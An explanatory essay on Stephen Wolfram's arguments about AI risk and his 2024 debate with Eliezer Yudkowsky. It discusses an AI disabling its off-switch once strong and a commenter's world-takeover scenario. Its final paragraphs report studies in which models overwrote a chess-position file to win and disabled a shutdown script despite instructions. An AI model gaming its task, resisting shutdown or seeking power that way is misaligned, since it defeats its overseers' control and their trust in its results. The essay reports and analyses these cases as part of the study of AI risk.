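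One of Wolfram's cellular automata is a better test of the supposed trade-off. It starts with a block of n coloured cells and should end with 2n. In between, it makes a complicated pattern, bounded on the right by a white edge that either stays put or moves left. Wolfram shows that the pattern could repeat for ever only if the edge stopped moving, which would require the black cells inside to die out completely. Those cells follow rule 122, under which that never happens, so the edge keeps moving into the pattern until the pattern settles. This short proof establishes the property Wolfram cares about, that the automaton doubles every input correctly, even though the pattern looks hard to predict.

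Even so, he concludes that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything computationally significant. If "complete" means a short description of everything the program will ever do, this is close to the definition of irreducibility. If it means a proof that the program meets its specification, there are counterexamples, such as CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. CompCert translates programs written in C into machine code, with a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves their behaviour. The proof applies even to a C program that runs rule 30, because it shows that the two versions behave the same way without predicting what they will do.

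Wolfram has a stronger case about neural networks. In January 2026, Wolfram (2026) gave the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. He thought nobody has any idea how to prove that it will never call an elephant a dog. In his view, training builds a network the way a mason builds a wall from whatever stones are lying around, so there may be no simple reason for any particular feature of the network. He called the results of research into networks' inner mechanisms "extremely unconvincing". Proving the claim about elephants would also first require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show an elephant.

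People who seek provable safety try to avoid needing to understand the network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. In one version, the AI submits each plan with a proof that it is safe, and a small trusted program checks the proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and AI systems now write formal proofs millions of lines long. The weak points are the model and the specification. A proof that a plan is safe in a model of the world means little if the model omits whatever goes wrong. People can write the model and the specification for a narrow task, such as limiting a heater's power, but not yet for a plan that involves persuading people or running a company.

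This also limits the value of writing a constitution in computational language. In 2023 Wolfram conceded that such a document would contain "fuzzy" terms, which neural networks would have to interpret from examples. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is in ordinary English. It mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. A verifier can't check rules written in English, but translating a word like "harm" into code would help only if someone could define it. Wolfram also worried that AIs running the world under a fixed constitution would leave no room for the amendments that human law relies on. But people would be choosing to give AIs that much authority, since irreducibility doesn't force them to.

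In the January livestream, his only proposals about governance concerned AI-made images and video. He called a legal duty to label them "hopeless", because nobody can say how much editing makes a picture AI-generated, and cameras have long removed red eyes automatically. He thought a rule could work if it covered likenesses that people might mistake for a real person, much as trademark law covers names likely to cause confusion. The suggestion is modest, but like the heater's limit, it would regulate a result that someone can check.

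### No best program, and what follows for people

Wolfram's argument about extinction is that no system can be best at everything, so an AI could not keep improving itself until it dominates everything else. For any achievement one specifies, he argues, some other program does better. He therefore expects an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner, which people will live alongside as they do nature.

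He illustrates this with Turing machines that run for a long time and then halt. Among machines with two symbols, the longest such runs for one, two, three, four and five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. Adding a state always raises the maximum, so no machine has the longest run across all sizes, but each size has a longest run. The world has limited chips and electricity at any given time, so the theorem is compatible with one AI being the best in existence at every task that matters.

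The lack of an overall winner also wouldn't protect anyone far down the list. If people were the four-state machine, which runs for 107 steps, it wouldn't help them that some other machine outlasts the five-state one. An AI can be dangerous to people without being unbeatable, and Yudkowsky's case for extinction requires only that AIs become far more capable than humans.

Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, shows both effects by having small machines play matching pennies. In each round, both players choose one of two moves. The first player gains a point if the moves match and loses one if they differ. Each machine has a few states, and its opponent's last move determines which state comes next. There are 22 different two-state strategies, and the best of them averages about 0.15 points a round against the others. The best three-state machine averages 0.59 against the same 22, and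 the best four-state machine wins every round in the long run against 16 of them. Wolfram then made random changes to a ten-state machine, kept those that didn't lower its score, and ended up with one that eventually wins every round against all 22. It is large enough to use different groups of its states against different opponents. It still averages 0.60 against the 956 three-state strategies.

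The ten-state machine can itself be beaten. One opponent that beats it has a copy of its ten states and starts in the same one. In each state, the opponent makes the move that doesn't match the original's, then goes to the state that the original will enter in response to that move. The two machines are therefore always in the same state, and the opponent wins every round. Any machine of this kind can be beaten in the same way by an opponent no larger than itself. So Wolfram is right that this game has no ultimate winner, but the two-state machines still all lose to the ten-state one.

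Matching pennies is far simpler than any contest between people and AI, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can do well by cooperating, being larger helped a machine less. The best average score against the two-state machines rose only from about −0.87 for a two-state machine to −0.73 for a ten-state one. How badly people would fare against more capable AIs may therefore depend on whether the two sides have much to gain from each other. Wolfram concludes from the games that one usually has to run a competition to learn who wins. This is a reason to be uncertain about AI, but it gives no particular reason to expect that people will be safe.

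His comparison with nature has the same weakness. Ecosystems have no single winner, but species die out in them all the time, often because other species take their food or habitat. Wolfram himself points out that humans and their ancestors evolved alongside the rest of nature for billions of years, whereas AIs are new.

He also limits the argument to the long run. He warns that in the short term, the tendency to centralise AI could make its behaviour less stable than that of many competing systems. AIs might also pick up a "drive to win" from human examples, perhaps even against humans. He hopes that an AI constitution would break this link with humanity's competitive past during this period, which he considers the most dangerous, until the ecosystem reaches a balance. However, he has also argued that no constitution can guarantee what an AI will do.

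## The November 2024 debate with Yudkowsky and what followed

On 11 November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a four-hour, 19-minute conversation between Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone. He dislikes the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quotes him as saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk".

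### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky first argues that training does not determine a system's goals. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour on the training examples. He usually compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people came to want sex and sweet food, and then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.

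Langosco and colleagues produced a small case of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still jump over the obstacles, but it often pursued the wrong goal, running past the coin to the end of the level.

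Yudkowsky next argues that an AI can be very intelligent and still have goals that are worthless to people, a subject he discussed at length in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). More energy and matter would help with nearly any goal, and people need some of both to stay alive. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with the whole solar system available would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. In a September 2024 essay about the hope that an AI would do so, Yudkowsky pointed out that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and that billionaires don't hand $77 to everyone who would like it. But by the same arithmetic, an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them their sunlight, so his argument requires training to fail almost completely at making an AI care about them.

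The last step is instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch an AI off before it finishes its task. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%, whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips. If a failed attempt would certainly get the AI switched off, trying improves its odds only when the attempt is more than 90% likely to work. An AI might therefore leave the switch alone while it is weak and disable it once it is strong, even though its goal hasn't changed.

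How far an AI would go to achieve its goal is harder to settle. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* considered one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI told to copy a strawberry cell by cell. The commenter argued that the work might take decades of research and a nuclear war could ruin it, so the AI's safest plan would include taking over the world. The post's writer, who had listened to the debate, thought disabling the weapons would be easier. The commenter replied that governments would rebuild them, and that the power to prevent this for decades is close to the power to rule.

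The listener, who already expected AI to kill everyone, still couldn't see why a useful AI must pursue its goal that hard. This is a real gap in Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI content with a 90% chance of success has no reason to fight for the other 10%. He has to explain why training wouldn't produce an AI like that.

### Extinction, value and what machines want

The conversation reached irreducibility within seven minutes, according to the timestamps in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), but philosophy took up much of the first hour and a half. Wolfram doubted that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The post *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* quotes an AI-generated transcript in which he describes g, psychologists' index of general intelligence, as something "I've never really believed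 in". Yudkowsky's argument requires AIs to surpass people at the skills that would decide a conflict, such as planning and weapons research, but it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

About 20 minutes into the debate, Wolfram and Yudkowsky began discussing whether it would matter if AIs replaced humanity. Yudkowsky said that the universe "gets a little darker" whenever somebody is shot or dies of old age. Wolfram answered, "Viscerally, I agree with you," but said he found it difficult scientifically. He said that "ethics is not a scientific field" and that he could imagine people who care more about the planet than about the humans on it.

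*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* answers that claims about minds and values can be objectively true, because people reason about each other reliably by asking what they would do in the other's place. A commenter below it replied more simply that AI safety is a matter of public policy, which takes people's preferences as given. A city doesn't have to prove that cholera is objectively bad before it cleans the water. Wolfram himself holds that goals have to come from people, and most people want to go on living. He may be right about ethics, but that has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone or whether people should try to stop it.

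Yudkowsky also did not object to artificial minds as such. Wolfram asked what would follow if Yudkowsky believed that only something with the exact design of a human brain can be conscious, and Yudkowsky replied, "I don't say that." Wolfram then asked whether gradually moving a person's thread of consciousness from a failing brain into an AI would preserve what Yudkowsky values. It is a good question about one possible future, but Yudkowsky's forecast concerns AIs that do not continue a person's consciousness.

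About 80 minutes in, they discussed how an AI would perceive physical laws. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, Wolfram argued that a mind running a million times faster than a human one might describe physics in a way that is valid but alien to people. He added that, to people, such a mind would still appear to obey physics as they describe it. The account points out that people can then ask in their own terms whether it will kill them.

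The longest of these disputes, from about 1:35 to 2:10, was about what it means for a machine to "want" something. Wolfram asked whether water wants to fall down, according to a live commentary that Zvi Mowshowitz relayed in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #90: The Wall*, 2024).

Everything a computer does has a mechanical explanation. A chess program moves its queen because a long series of additions and comparisons came out a certain way. The same move can also be explained by a goal, since the queen was under attack and the program was trying to win. Both explanations are true, but following the mechanism could take billions of steps, while knowing the goal lets even a beginner predict that the program will rarely give its queen away for nothing.

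In 1890, the psychologist William James drew a distinction that can be used to tell water from a chess program. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stay pressed against the card. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs over it or finds another way in. Water behaves like the filings, since it stays behind a dam even if a short climb would let it reach the sea. The test is to change the obstacles and see whether the system reaches the same end by a new route. A machine could pass this test without feeling anything, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only that it pass.

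Wolfram still had reason to be careful with the word "wants". While the coin was at the end of the level, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the game-playing agent's behaviour equally well. An explanation that names the wrong goal can predict behaviour perfectly until circumstances change.

### Random goals and mollusc shells

After two hours, the discussion moved to how machine learning assembles its solutions. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes Wolfram working out for himself how small accidental quirks in a trained network might cause unwanted behaviour later. He came to accept that an AI would probably have at least one goal that nobody intended, but doubted that a goal picked at random from all possible goals would usually be lethal.

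Wolfram compared possible goals to mollusc shells. A mollusc enlarges its shell by adding material at the opening, and a few numbers, such as how much faster one side grows than the other, determine whether the result is a flat coil, a tall spire or something like a clam. In *A New Kind of Science*, he varied these numbers systematically and argued that nearly every resulting shape occurs on some real mollusc. If goals are like this, filling the space of possible goals would produce great variety, and each goal would have some role in its surroundings.

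But the shells vary widely because, on Wolfram's account, their exact shape makes little difference to whether the animal survives. An AI's goal affects everything around it more as the AI becomes more capable. A few lethal goals could be enough, even if most are harmless. If 1% of random goals were lethal and people built 100 powerful AIs with independent goals, the chance that none had a lethal goal would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Wolfram could answer that the other AIs would stop the dangerous one, as in his argument that there will be no single winner. But they would have to be able and willing to stop it, and their goals are random too.

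Near the end Wolfram asked Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, since the two of them did not share the same intuitions. The listener found this exasperating, because Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to do that. It was a fair request all the same, and others had attempted it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before:

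| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AIs that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. If all six probabilities were 95%, the product would be 74%. The numbers are judgements, so the calculation can't settle the argument, but two people can use it to find which claim they disagree on. Wolfram's doubt about random goals applies mainly to the fourth and fifth claims.

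### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Neither the shells nor the missing calculation depends on irreducibility, Wolfram's most distinctive contribution. An example that Yudkowsky often uses helps show whether irreducibility weakens the case for doom. In the questions after his TED talk, he said that nobody can predict exactly where a stronger chess program will move. Anyone who could would be able to play just as well by making the same moves. But you can still predict who will win.

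Chess players have Elo ratings, from which a formula gives the expected result. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 400 points this is 1/1.1, or 91%. For 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 99%, so the stronger player can expect about 99 points from 100 games. The weaker player may be unable to foresee any of the decisive moves. In Wolfram's terms, the result is a pocket of reducibility, like the coarse versions of cellular automata that keep the large-scale pattern and discard the detail. Irreducibility therefore doesn't stop Yudkowsky from forecasting that a far more capable AI would win a conflict with people.

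Wolfram can reply that somebody has to find the pocket of reducibility before using it to make predictions. Elo forecasts rely on records of many games, and nobody has a record of contests between humanity and something smarter. Both sides in chess also have a known goal, whereas Yudkowsky says nobody knows an AI's goals. In his March 2023 essay, Wolfram warned that any attempt to predict how the history of AI will unfold runs into irreducibility, which counts against a confident forecast of extinction as much as against any other.

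Yudkowsky's answer has to be instrumental convergence, which is supposed to make an AI's behaviour broadly predictable whatever its final goal. If it holds for most goals that training might produce, then doom is a pocket of reducibility, meaning it can be predicted without working through every step. If it doesn't hold, the chess example shows only that an AI would win if it chose to fight. Computational irreducibility doesn't settle whether instrumental convergence holds, and it doesn't support a forecast of safety either.

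Wolfram also argues that an AI can't escape irreducibility. In an August 2025 interview on Into the Impossible, *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, he said that even superintelligent AIs may hit hard computational limits. Imperfect measurement imposes a separate limit. If a small error in measuring a system doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Even with perfect measurements, an AI would have no shortcut through an irreducible process, so it couldn't work out a takeover years ahead in every detail.

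Chess players don't do that either. The stronger one sees somewhat further and adjusts as the game goes on. Spare resources are also more useful in an unpredictable world because they help with whatever happens next, so irreducibility may even strengthen the incentive to acquire them. The important question is how much extra intelligence helps. In noughts and crosses it doesn't help against a competent opponent, who can always force a draw. A conflict over the real world probably lies somewhere between that and chess, and the theory doesn't indicate where.

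### How listeners received it

Many listeners who already worried about AI found the debate frustrating. Commenters on LessWrong complained that Wolfram had not read the basic arguments and kept returning to irreducibility when it made no difference. One remembered Yudkowsky comparing himself to a man reporting a forest fire to someone who first wants a definition of fire. Another partly blamed Yudkowsky, whose style tends not to persuade people new to his ideas. Mowshowitz skipped the recording on the advice of people on Twitter and judged from what he had read that the debate was "not the conversation most worth having".

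Others valued the questions. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who had watched the whole debate, thought Wolfram was learning the subject in public and felt a scientific duty to pick apart even claims he was inclined to accept. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) describes the exchange as much better than expected. It says the two reached a meeting of minds in the fourth hour and suggests that the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words.

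A LessWrong commenter was impressed enough to forecast how Wolfram's position might change. Wolfram had said he couldn't process the arguments "in real time", and the commenter expected him to think them over slowly and perhaps find no reassurance. The commenter gave a 20% chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose allowing ambitious frontier AI research to continue, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic, but thought he would most likely stay silent or express non-committal curiosity.

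### What Wolfram has said since

The 18 months ended in May 2026 without any known declaration of that kind from Wolfram. His fullest treatment of superhuman minds in that time is his essay of 21 May 2025, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* He starts from the difference between a cat, which by his figures has some 100 million neurons, and a human, who has about 100 billion. Humans, apparently unlike cats, have language in which they can combine words into endless new meanings. He asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons might be able to do.

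Wolfram answers that brains survive in an irreducible world by exploiting pockets of reducibility. They take in signals from millions of sensory cells and reduce them to a few decisions about what to do next. A concept such as "rock" marks one of these pockets, because it lets a brain treat countless different images alike. A human language has about 30,000 common words, while a neural network may already form millions of concepts, most without a name. A larger brain could hold more concepts, build higher levels of abstraction on them and control more things at once. People can fly helicopters, for example, but couldn't fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the control.

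The larger brain would still run into irreducibility eventually. But Wolfram compares a person listening to such a mind to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". He doesn't discuss danger in the essay, but this comparison grants much of what Yudkowsky's argument requires. If a larger mind can use regularities that people can't see, it has an advantage over them even though neither can predict everything. Humans have a similar advantage over dogs, which do well beside humans mainly because humans like them.

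The essay also bears on the dispute about wanting. Wolfram suggests that people's firm belief in their own purposes may come from the way a brain narrows everything down to a single stream of decisions. A neural network freed from tasks such as producing the next token would be "just doing computation", with no obvious purpose. Companies, however, build agents that turn large amounts of information into a stream of actions, which is the arrangement Wolfram associates with purpose.

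In his livestreams, Wolfram has mostly kept to practical matters. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he repeated that LLMs need outside tools to run code and added that people do too. On 19 May 2026, about when the forecast expired, he warned that people get into trouble when an AI writes 300 lines of code for them and they can't follow it even after the AI explains it. He recommended his own Wolfram Language (*Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript*, 2026). The worry there is that people lose track of what their software does, which can happen even if the software has no goals.

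According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary of the debate, Wolfram questioned whether AIs would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. Experiments with AI agents have since provided some evidence on this question. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win against a very strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes overwrote the file that stored the position, giving itself a winning one.

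By James's test, the model behaved like Romeo, because when it couldn't beat its opponent by ordinary play, it found another way to win. The researchers had not suggested cheating to it, whereas GPT-4o, an older model, cheated only after they told it that normal play would not work. The study is evidence that AIs can pursue goals in Yudkowsky's sense. It is less relevant to Wolfram's question about random goals, because people had given the model its task.

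*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025) reports another Palisade finding, one closer to instrumental convergence. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script. In one set of tests it did so in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The model may have been trying to stay running or merely clearing an obstacle from its task, and the count alone doesn't show which.
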